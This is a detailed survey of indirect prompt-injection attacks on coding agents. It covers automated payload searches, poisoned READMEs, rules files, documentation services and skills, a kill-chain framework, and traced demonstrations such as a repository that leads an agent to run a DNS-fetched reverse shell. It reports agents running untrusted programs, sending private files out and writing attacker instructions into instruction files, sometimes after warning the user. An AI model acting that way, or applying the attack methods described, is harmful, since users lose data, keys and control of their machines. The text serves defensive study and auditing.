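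For attackers without the model's weights, they used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). An attacker model writes several variants of a payload, and a judge model scores the agent's first response to each from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best eight, has the attacker model write new variants of those, and repeats this to a depth of five. For attackers with the weights, they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens and swaps them over 800 steps. The gradient, calculated from the weights, estimates which swaps would make the model more likely to agree.

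| Search, against Qwen3-4B | Success rate | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, payload for one task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| GCG, payload for one task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| TAP, one payload for many tasks | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |
| GCG, one payload for many tasks | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |

TAP, which doesn't use the target model's weights, did better in less time than the attack that does, although it also required calls to GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the judge. In a smaller test, choosing token swaps at random worked about as well as following the gradient. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives little protection against this kind of search.

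The choice of attacker model mattered much more. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 in the search for a payload that works on many tasks, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Because of safety training, some attacker models refused to write a payload, and some wrote one that included a warning to the target that the text was malicious.

GPT-5 was a far harder target than Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and tried every resulting payload six times. Against GPT-5, the payloads written for many tasks succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but they broke 30% of the task pairs at least once. Most runs failed even on those pairs, so a search that stops at its first success can end with a payload that rarely works again.

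Unreliable scores also misdirect the search. Of the attempts that the judge marked as successes, only 52% achieved the attacker's goal against Qwen3-4B, and 29% against GPT-5. A check that reports only success or failure avoids this problem, but it gives the search no way to rank candidates while they all fail. *Learning to Inject* (2026) addresses this by training a small model to write suffixes and rewarding each one by comparison with the best so far.

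More detailed feedback can also make the search worse. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an attacker that is given only the number of times each candidate payload succeeded. Each candidate is tested on several user requests that lead the agent to the same document, because one success could be luck. Against GPT-4o-mini with a filter that deletes suspicious sentences, the attacker succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

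Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker each candidate's filter score and the reason it had failed, imitating the well-informed attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026). The success rate after six rounds fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser had concentrated on getting text past the filter, and the agent was less likely to act on the resulting text. A different optimiser might have used the information better, but giving the attacker more information doesn't automatically make a test harder.

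The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how much GPU time a search takes. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt by their own attacker took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, while one by PIMiner, whose attacker model reasons at length before writing, took about 14 seconds. A defender who reads that an agent withstood 100 attempts therefore also needs to know which attacker made them.

### What knowledge of the agent's instructions adds

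Chen and colleagues extended IterInject to Claude Code. They intercepted the traffic between their own copy of Claude Code and its model, read the system prompt and internal message formats, and wrote 12 disguises that imitated them. Another 27 disguises were not specific to Claude Code. The agent's task was to summarise a file that contained the payload, and the attacker had nine possible goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote up to ten versions of the payload for each of the 351 combinations of disguise and goal.

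At least one payload fully succeeded for five of the nine goals. These included reading a sensitive file and making a network request, but none of the three goals that required a lasting change to files. Of the 46 combinations that succeeded, 33 only made the agent repeat a set phrase. For the other eight goals, the imitations of Claude Code's formats succeeded in 8 of 96 combinations (8.3%), and the general disguises succeeded in 5 of 216 (2.3%).

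Imitation probably helped, though the counts are small and the optimiser could copy from earlier successes. It wasn't essential, because a general disguise gave the best result for four of the five goals. The 12 imitations were designed for a specific target, but Chen and colleagues didn't try them on another framework, and nobody has shown that they fail elsewhere.

The experiment is weaker evidence about Claude Code as most people use it. It ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model, and the framework approved every tool call automatically.

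In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much knowing an agent's instructions helps an attacker. They hid the payload in a tool's description, which the agent reads whatever the user asks for, and tried to make the agent run a malicious command. The attacker must first get the user to install the tool. To develop the payloads, they rebuilt five coding agents, including Cursor and Copilot, from leaked system prompts and tool definitions, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model. The optimiser used these prompts and definitions to write the first payload and to revise it after each failure, for up to 20 rounds with two new versions in each.

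When the search optimised payloads on two user requests, the average success rate on new requests was 70%. Without the instructions, the average was 20%, ranging from zero on Windsurf to 61% on the rebuilt version of Cline, so keeping the instructions secret would have protected some agents much better than others. When the optimiser was given related instructions that other people had posted online instead of the exact ones, the rate was 71%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a perfect copy. All of these rates count the agent's first response, because the simulated agents didn't run any tools.

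### How far a tuned payload carries

A payload tuned on one set of tasks can work on others, at least on a weak model. Hofer and colleagues searched for a payload that works on many tasks, leaving AgentDojo's travel tasks out of the search. TAP's payloads did nearly as well on the travel tasks as on the tasks used in the search when the target was Qwen3-4B, but they never worked on the travel tasks when the target was GPT-5.

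Moving a payload to another model is harder. Hofer and colleagues tested seven other models with GCG payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The success rates were between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GCG's payloads are mostly strings of meaningless tokens, and Hofer and colleagues didn't repeat the test with TAP's readable payloads.

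Payloads written by people can transfer between models much better, depending on which model they first beat. In the public competition, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A payload that beats a strong model is therefore likely to be useful against many others, but practising on a cheap open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

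How well payloads transfer between models also depends on the agent framework. Xie and colleagues took their best payloads, which had succeeded 87% of the time against simulated agents running Claude 4 Sonnet, and tried them on the same agents running GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate fell to 26%. On the simulated Copilot it dropped from 85% to almost nothing, but on the simulated Cline running GPT-5 it was still 95%.

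An attacker can also reuse a model trained to write payloads, rather than the payloads themselves. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attacker models, first against GPT-5-nano and then against the more resistant GPT-5.6 models. The training tasks all came from one GitHub-based set, but the trained models also worked on other kinds of task, on a second benchmark and against models they hadn't trained on. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the released attacker model against Qwen3.6-35B, its first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in only 5 of 97 scenarios, even with 100 attempts at each.

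### From the laboratory to an attacker

All of these searches depend on seeing the outcome of each trial. Someone who plants a payload in a public README normally can't tell whether an agent refused it, ignored it or never opened the file. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who diverts payments can count those that arrive, though not the attempts that failed. In their experiment, every candidate faced the same requests, so the counts were comparable. On the open internet, one payload may succeed more times than another because more agents read it. An agent that reviews code on a public project probably reveals more to an attacker, since outsiders can usually read its comments.

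Every failed trial on somebody else's agent also risks discovery. Suppose the owner notices 1% of failed attempts. The chance that n failures all go unnoticed is

P(undetected) = (1 − 0.01)^n

which is 94% for 6 failures and 0.5% for 529, the budget of one of the searches against Claude Haiku 5.5. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody in these studies measured the real figure.

An attacker can avoid both problems by testing payloads in private. Anyone can install Claude Code or OpenHands, plant payloads in a test project and read the full transcript, as Chen and colleagues did. But the attacker still has to guess the target's model, permission settings and request. Xie and colleagues' results give some idea of how much success rates fall when the test setup differs from the target. Payloads that succeeded 87% of the time on their simulated agents succeeded 50% of the time on the real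 products. For handwritten payloads, the rate fell from 50% to 2%. Testing on the actual product should narrow the gap, but none of these studies tested that.

Developers can practise attacks on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained an attacker model against a changing population of defending agents, using about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace (2026) reports in *GPT-Red* that the attacker reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and also works on models and frameworks it wasn't trained against. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. An outside attacker is unlikely to have comparable resources, but would need only one payload that works.

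These studies don't compare two releases of one agent either, so we have to infer the effect of an update. Xie and colleagues' test with inexact instructions imitates an attacker who finds an outdated copy online, but the search still revised its payloads against the current simulated agent. The drop from 87% to 26% after the model changed is closer to the effect a major update might have.

Damianakis and Psounis took payloads that had worked on an unprotected agent in 351 scenarios, added a defence to the agent, and replayed each payload once without revising it. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked, depending on which of three defences they added.

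An update may therefore stop most tuned payloads, but an attacker who tests payloads on a private copy of the agent can install the same update and search again. A TAP search for one task took Hofer and colleagues a little over half an hour. A defender who replays last month's payloads on the new version and sees them fail learns very little about what a new search would find.

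## Checking how far an agent obeys documentation

An attacker who writes documentation has an advantage because the user has often told the agent to follow it. One simple safety rule is for agents to treat text in files and web pages as information, never as instructions. This rule works for summarising email but not for installing a project by following its README, because the install steps are instructions.

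The agent therefore has to judge each step. A careful agent could notice from the text alone that some harmful steps don't belong to the task, such as sending a private file to a stranger while installing a program. Other harmful steps look exactly like part of the task. If a guide lists four packages to install and an attacker controls one of them, the wording may not reveal this. The agent would have to find out who publishes each package, or ask the user.

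### How documentation reaches the agent

An agent usually opens a README with a tool call, so the text arrives as tool output, and the agent may then open pages the README links to. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is already in the context when the agent starts work, as guidance from the project's owner. When the agent uses a tool to query a documentation service about a library, the developer may never see the text it returns, because that text may not be in the project.

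An agent loads each skill's short description first and the full text only when it uses the skill. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that this can mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who skims the description and studies the main text pays least attention to the part that always reaches the model, even if the agent never uses the skill. If the skill includes a script, the agent can run it without loading its code into the context, so the model receives only the output.

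A skill's author can also list the tools the skill may use. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code checks this list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores it.

### README files

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent carries out a harmful step it finds in a README. Its benchmark, ReadSecBench, has one README file from each of 500 GitHub projects, with 100 projects each in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. An annotator added a payload to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The payloads told the agent to send a file of private data to an outside recipient, and some also told it to delete the traces.

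The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to a terminal, the file system and the network. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached an outside server, so sending the wrong file or a placeholder was a failure. Under this definition, which is stricter than the one many studies use, Kao and colleagues report success rates of up to 85%. The programming language and the payload's position in the file made little difference.

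Phrasing mattered more, and direct commands worked best. Requests on behalf of the team and appeals to company policy had moderate success. Polite suggestions led to more refusals, and in the logs the agent tended to skip them as optional. The most effective wording was also the most common in setup guides, which consist largely of commands.

The researchers also moved the payload from the README to a page up to five links away. The table shows how many of seven trials succeeded for each of three ways of sending the file.

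| How the agent was to send the file | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an online document service | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy to a server with a shell command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Attach to an email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total, out of 21 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The agent rarely emailed the file, perhaps because its training had made it careful with messages to other people, but it would upload or copy the same file when told to.

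The effect of link depth is much less certain. A result of 6 out of 7 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. Even in the totals, the drop from 15 to 9 could easily be due to chance. A chart in the paper shows the same pattern, and its caption gives a far larger sample of 200 READMEs in each of three runs, so the general shape is more believable than any single cell. Kao and colleagues think the agent grows more cautious as it follows more links, but it may also just stop opening them.

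One proposed defense is to let agents follow only one level of documentation links. Results from the same paper give little support for this, because payloads in the README or one link away were among the most successful.

### Other agents and models

Kao and colleagues tried four agents, and only Anthropic's completed the theft. OpenDevin (now OpenHands) found the file and issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The paper reports that all four agents attempted the injected instructions 100% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its report that Anthropic's agent sometimes refused.

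To compare models, the researchers built a simulated agent and tested it on 150 of the READMEs with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini Pro. Some of the agent's tools would have leaked private data if they had been real, and an attack succeeded if the agent called any of them. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. These rates count attempts to leak data, so they aren't comparable with the 85% rate, which counts only cases where the file arrived.

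All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The Context Hub experiment described below used newer models, which differed from each other far more than these four did.

### Whether readers or detectors notice

Kao and colleagues asked 15 people at a European university, most of them with a technical background, to each read three of the poisoned READMEs and mark anything that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified the payload. Just over half of the 45 reviews noted nothing abnormal, and 40% mentioned only grammar or odd phrasing. In the rest, the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

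Nobody told the readers to look for an attack, so the study measures how often people notice one by accident. A security reviewer would probably notice more often. The study had only 15 readers, so it could have found that none noticed even if about a fifth of such people would.

The detectors did better than the paper's summary suggests. Kao and colleagues tested 12 scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit for filtering a model's input, and six language models, which they simply asked whether a README was safe. Eight of the scanners caught nothing. The table gives the share of files that each of the others flagged.

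| Detector | Clean README | Payload in README | Payload behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize scanner | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings scanner | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
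| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners flag clean files about as often as poisoned ones, which makes them useless here. They look for commands and addresses, and installation guides are full of both. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the payloads in the README itself with no false alarms. They did badly when the payload was behind a link, probably because they were given only the README. Running the detector again on each page the agent opens might close much of that gap, but the study didn't test this.

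Every rate in the table is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten files of each kind. If so, a detector with no false alarms in the test could still flag up to about 26% of clean files in general. Even a much lower rate would make most alarms false when poisoned files are rare. If one README in a thousand is poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned files and flags 1% of clean ones would raise about 11 alarms per thousand files, of which only 0.9 would be real on average. Ten clean files are too few to establish whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough for this use.

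GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested in both experiments. As detectors, they flagged 90% and 80%, respectively, of the READMEs that contained a payload, and as agents they complied at least 46% of the time. The experiments used different samples, but it seems a model can often recognise a harmful instruction when asked to judge the document and still follow it when asked to do the installation.

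### Rules files

Cursor, an AI code editor, takes instructions from rules files, which developers often download from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone tampers with such a file. Their system, AIShellJack, has 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do after breaking into a computer. The researchers took the commands from an existing set of security tests and described each one in neutral technical language. They put the payloads in five popular rules files, paired each file with a suitable project, and asked the editor to refactor the code according to the rules.

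Both editors tested, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, were set to run commands without user approval. On one TypeScript project, the attack success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with automatic model selection. With Claude 4 Sonnet in both editors, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the editor also made a difference. Across all five projects, Cursor's highest rate was 84.1%.

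A program compared the intended attack with the commands that the editor ran. Liu and colleagues checked 339 of the program's verdicts by hand and found 99.1% of them correct, although about a tenth of the successful attacks hadn't fully run. They ran each test only once.

Some of the payloads are instructions that a legitimate rules file might also contain, such as listing the environment variables. In Cursor, payloads that gathered system information succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 56% for those that sent data out. The overall success rate therefore partly measures obedience to odd but harmless-looking requests.

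The framing of the payload had a very large effect. Liu and colleagues normally presented the command as a compulsory first step and said that it was for debugging. They varied this with 20 payloads in Cursor:

| Framing | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory first step, for debugging | 15 |
| Compulsory first step only | 17 |
| For debugging only | 0 |
| Almost no framing | 1 |
| Original framing, elsewhere in the file | 19 |

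Calling the step compulsory was enough for the attack to work, but the excuse about debugging did not work by itself. The attacks succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20 with each of five different user requests, including one to rewrite the README, so the request hardly mattered. This may not hold for newer agents, since Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 followed none of the plainly worded extra instructions in the PoisonedSkills experiment.

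Requiring approval for terminal commands would have stopped some of these attacks, but it isn't a complete defense. When Liu and colleagues changed the payloads to instruct Cursor to write the commands into the project's source code, its output contained the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later runs the program also runs those commands, without an approval prompt from the editor.

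### Documentation from a service

Context Hub, an open-source tool introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, supplies agents with programming guides written by volunteers. Contributors propose guides on GitHub, and agents can fetch a guide once a maintainer accepts it. In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing tool called LAP, tested what a poisoned guide could do and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli has an interest in the outcome, but the post gives the full test design and all the counts.

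Shmueli wrote two guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each included instructions to install a nonexistent package and to add a line to the project's CLAUDE.md saying that the package was required. The code examples also used the package. The poisoned guides stayed on the test machine, where Context Hub served them to Claude Code as if they had come from its public collection. Three Claude models built each project 40 times apiece, with ten runs at each of four effort settings. After every run, a script searched the project's files for the package.

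| Result, out of 40 runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: package added to the project | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: CLAUDE.md changed | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: agent warned the user | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: package added to the project | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: CLAUDE.md changed | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: agent warned the user | 0 | 19 | 9 |

The results depended almost entirely on the model. Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned a problem. Opus never added it, but wrote the package into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the Stripe runs. CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, so a later session would load the line as the project's own guidance, with no sign that it came from a third-party guide.

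In some runs, Sonnet warned the user that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. Sonnet added the package less often at higher effort, in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. More effort didn't make Opus less likely to change CLAUDE.md. On Stripe, Opus changed that file in 5 of 20 runs at the lower settings and 10 of 20 at the higher ones.

The system prompt made the test easier for the attacker because it told the agent to look everything up in Context Hub and to follow the setup steps. The two guides also differed in structure, so the gap between Plaid and Stripe may be unrelated to how well known the services are. Since the package didn't exist, the test shows only what the agents wrote to disk, not what would have run.

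According to Shmueli, Context Hub did not check the content of guides for instructions or unknown packages. Security fixes proposed by other people were still waiting for review during the test, while new guides were often accepted within hours.

Context7, a similar service from the company Upstash, had a related flaw called ContextCrush. Its custom rules feature passed an attacker's text to agents unfiltered. The security company Noma disclosed the problem in February 2026, and Upstash published a fix on 23 February, as Shmueli recounts. The fix closed that route, but agents still depend on whatever the service sends.

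### Documentation that changes after review

All of these experiments used text that stayed the same throughout the test, but real documentation changes, sometimes after a user has approved it. Li and colleagues explain that when a user installs a skill, the approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents. If the author, or somebody who has taken over the author's account, later edits the skill, the old approval still applies to the new text.

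Updates make it easy to deliver a harmful edit to skills that users have already installed. Orca Security examined a skill platform whose update command refreshes every installed skill at once. The platform scanned skills when they first appeared and again only once they became popular, so a harmful edit made between the two scans could go unnoticed.

An attacker may not even have to edit the skill. The security company AIR published one that told agents to install software by following instructions on a website that AIR controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and then advertised it on Instagram. The scanners that AIR tested checked only the skill's own files, which were clean. AIR changed the website after the skill had passed. The company says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, and The Next Web's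 *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* also attributes that figure only to AIR.

Recording a hash of the skill's files, a short fingerprint that changes whenever they do, would detect an edit to the skill. It would not have detected this attack because those files never changed.

Li and colleagues report that the same company surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about 12%, relied on untrusted outside instructions. Those skills had 6.7 million installations in total. The survey counts skills exposed to this kind of change, and most of them may link to good documentation.

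A skill can also pass a scan and still do something the user would forbid. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) looked at 29,257 skills that three scanners and a further automated judge had all rated clean. Of these, 705 (about 2.4%) instructed the agent to do something that many organisations don't allow without supervision, mostly downloading and running code. One publisher accounted for 506 of them, and the other 199 (about 0.7% of the clean skills) came from 134 publishers.

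Criminals have also used the delay between review and attack. In August 2026 Zenity (2026), which sells security software for agents, announced finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Some looked harmless and fetched the attacker's instructions only when they ran. One had more than 250,000 installations and had gone undetected for months.

The largest group was on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the attackers copied real skills under similar names, left them harmless while installations accumulated, and then changed them to steal passwords and keys. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the displayed install count had passed 1.7 million when the researchers noticed the group on 1 August. That count can include many downloads by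 the same person. It may also be inflated, since Orca Security used simple web requests to raise install counts on the platform it examined.

Zenity recommends running a skill in a sandbox with fake passwords and watching what it does, and has released a free service for this. This can catch behaviour that a scan of the files would miss. But the test shows only what the skill and its linked pages do on that day, so it can miss an attacker who waits another week.

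Removing a bad skill is difficult too. Li and colleagues write that the platforms took down the listings within twelve hours of hearing about them, but that copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. In *GitSkills* (2026), a collection of skills from GitHub, 50.5% of the files were exact duplicates of another file. A private copy protects its owner from later changes to the original, but the owner also misses any later fixes.

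### Making an inventory

A defender needs to know what an agent reads to judge how exposed it is. An inventory should list every text the agent loads, who can change it, and which version someone last checked.

| Text | When the agent loads it | Who can change it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other project documents | When it opens them | Anyone whose changes the project accepts, or the author of a change under review | When the file changes |
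| Instruction files | Usually at the start of a session | The same people, and any agent or skill that can write to the folder | When the file changes, including after the agent's own edits |
| Skill descriptions | At the start of every session | The publisher, or whoever controls the publisher's account | At every update |
| Skill texts and scripts | When it uses the skill | The publisher, or whoever controls the publisher's account | At every update |
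| Guides from a documentation service | At each request | Contributors and the company or project that runs the service | At each request, unless there is a saved copy |
| Linked web pages | When it follows the link | Whoever controls the site | At each visit, unless there is a saved copy |

Session logs are a better starting point than memory. A developer who lists every file the agent opened and every address it contacted from a week of logs will probably find texts that nobody thought of as documentation. Logs can omit material that the framework loads automatically, so instruction files and installed skills need to be checked separately. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises treating a skill like any other software dependency, which means reading its main text, scripts, reference files and outside links and comparing each with what the skill is supposed to do.

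The date of the last check is useful only together with the version checked. For a file in the project, the version can be the commit, which identifies one saved state of the code. For a skill, it can be a hash of the whole folder. A live web page has no fixed version, so either save a copy and point the agent to that, or list the page as unchecked even if somebody read it recently.

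## Tracing an attack from a document to the damage

An inventory shows where an attacker's text could enter, but not what could happen next. The damage often comes several tool calls later, in a step with no obvious connection to the document. To find the connection, a defender can go through the agent's log in order and record, for each step, what the agent read, how it interpreted the text, what it did, and which control could have stopped that action.

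### The promptware kill chain

In computer security, a kill chain is a list of the stages an attack passes through to reach its goal, which defenders use to look for places to interrupt it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to prompt injection. It uses "promptware" for prompts that work like malware by exploiting the language model inside an application. The paper defines seven stages and applies them to 36 published attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts in the table below are totals from the paper's case-by-case table, and the last column below gives one possible control for each stage.

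| Stage | What the attacker gains | Cases out of 36 | A control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The text is in the model's context | 36 | Fix the plan of action before the agent reads untrusted text |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions forbid | 33 | Train the model to resist |
| Reconnaissance | The agent finds out which files, tools and data are within reach | 1 | Give the agent only the access that the task needs |
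| Persistence | The attack survives into later sessions | 17 | Ask the user before the agent changes its memory or settings |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | 2 | Block unknown web addresses |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | 11 | Keep the agent's tools and accounts separate |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the data, the money or control of the machine | 36 | Run commands in a sandbox |

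Privilege escalation and reconnaissance have slightly different meanings here than in an ordinary break-in. A language model has no administrator account to take over, so privilege escalation means getting the model to use abilities it normally withholds. An attacker can skip this stage by asking only for things the model would do anyway. Reconnaissance normally comes before a break-in, but here the agent does it after it reads the injected text. An attacker who wrote the payload for a known framework doesn't need reconnaissance, which may be why only one case in 36 includes it.

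Persistence is weak when a poisoned document acts again only if the agent happens to retrieve it again, and strong when a poisoned memory or setting affects every later session. Command and control depends on persistence and on the agent fetching text from the internet. Several other attackers in the sample took remote control of a machine, but they used ordinary malware after the agent had run their code, so Brodt and colleagues don't count those cases as command and control.

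Lateral movement can take an attack far from where it began. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a chain, worked out by Adnan Khan, that leads from an issue title to the production releases of the coding tool Cline. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent that sorted incoming issues had permission to run shell commands. Removing that permission would have ended the chain at its first step.

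None of the 3 attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. No attack had more than five. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks are growing into multi-step campaigns. They may be right, but the 2023 group is tiny, and they chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend could partly reflect what researchers considered worth publishing.

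One stage can cover many tool calls, so a useful trace has a row for each thing the agent did.

### An error that comes with its own remedy

On 25 June 2026, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0DIN, published a demonstration that is hard to understand without such a trace. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only a public GitHub project could run code on the machine of anyone who opens it with Claude Code. The project had to contain no malicious code, and the developer asked only to get it running.

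| What the agent read | What it took it to be | What happened next | A control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup notes with an install step and a one-time initialisation step | Normal project guidance | The agent installed the packages and tried to use the program | Open unfamiliar projects only on a disposable machine |
| An error saying that the program was not initialised, and how to initialise it | A routine fault with a known fix | The agent ran the initialisation step | Read the script behind the step before running it |
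| Nothing new | Part of the initialisation | The script looked up a text record on the attacker's domain and ran the contents as a command | Cut off network access during setup |
| Two lines of output reporting that setup had finished | Success | The attacker had a command line on the developer's machine | Block outgoing connections to unknown servers, and keep keys and passwords off the machine |

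The record was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses and can also hold short pieces of text. The record's contents opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets someone elsewhere run commands on it. The attacker then had all the developer's permissions, including access to any keys stored in the environment, and could install something that would remain after disconnecting.

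A reviewer who reads the whole project won't find the payload because the project doesn't contain it. The setup notes look normal, since many programs must be initialised before they can run, and the script appears to fetch a configuration value. Someone watching the network would see only a name lookup, which computers make all the time. The record's contents are encoded, so a search for known attack commands would miss them. The attacker can also change the record at any time without touching the project, so checking it today doesn't show what it will contain tomorrow. The skill that AIR linked to its own website had the same problem.

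Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch the attack, but they report no scanner tests. A review of the script can't find the payload, but it can find the line that runs whatever text the lookup returns. A careful reviewer should reject that line without needing to know what the record says.

The attack would also work on a person who followed the setup notes without reading the script. An agent makes it more likely to succeed, because the agent reads the error and applies the suggested fix on its own, and the developer may see neither. The text contained no request for the model to break a rule. In Brodt and colleagues' terms, the demonstration needs only two stages, initial access and action on objective, because the remote control runs outside the model, but such an attack can do as much harm as one with five stages.

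The post doesn't give the model, the version of Claude Code or the number of attempts. It shows that the chain can work, but not that it usually does. It also assumes that the developer had already authorised the agent's tools. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since the user would have seen only the initialisation step. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the contents of any script a command starts, and of anything the script fetches. Showing the script is simple, but showing what it fetches is harder because that text isn't on the machine until the script is running.

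### A program that passes the agent's inspection

An attacker who expects the agent to read the script can prepare for that too. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on agents that check other people's code for security flaws. The institute took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and added a few files. It then asked an agent to test the library's security.

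A short passage in the README recommended a security-checking script to contributors. The script referred to well-known code-checking tools, but it also started a compiled program that carried the payload. Compiled programs are hard to read, so the institute added the source code of a harmless program with the same name. The institute also copied some text from the harmless program into the malicious one, because Claude Code often looks inside such files before running them. The agent found the script through the README, assumed it was part of the requested check, examined the program and its supposed source, and ran it without asking the user.

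The attack worked on these versions:

- Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8
- Codex 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5

Both frameworks ran in modes where a classifier, not the user, approves most commands. The institute designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but the same payload worked unchanged on the other models and on Codex, for a total of four models and two frameworks.

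In some runs, Sonnet 5 pointed out that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 pointed out that the program didn't match its source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the institute asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, neither found one. In a blunter, real-world attempt, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the user's tests and code. According to the brief, Claude Code detected and stopped it, while other agents didn't.

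An agent checking code it doesn't trust shouldn't run programs that came with that code. Following this simple rule would have stopped this attack. Reading the programs first wasn't enough, because the attacker had written the evidence the agent relied on.

The AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no counts. It says the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, but that it told them about it. It mentions no fix. All four Claude Code versions tested predate the change of default mode in 2.1.283, so anyone using a later version would have to repeat the test to find out whether the attack still works. Repeating it is fairly easy because the institute has published the files with a harmless program in place of the payload.

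The brief also argues against the US government's plans to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence, and it advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. Its claim that sandboxes won't solve the problem relies on flaws that other people found in them. The demonstration ended once the program ran and didn't include an attempt to escape from a sandbox.

### A setting that removes later approvals

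The first harmful step in exploiting CVE-2025-53773, a 2025 flaw, was a small edit to a settings file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor could write to files in the project folder without asking, and that the changes took effect at once. One of those files held the project's settings, and an experimental setting in it turned off every request for confirmation.

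The attacker could place the injection in source code, a web page or a GitHub issue. The injection contained instructions for Copilot to turn on that setting and then run a terminal command, which could differ by operating system. With the setting on, the command no longer needed the user's approval. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in this attack, including persistence, because the changed setting stays in the folder after the session ends.

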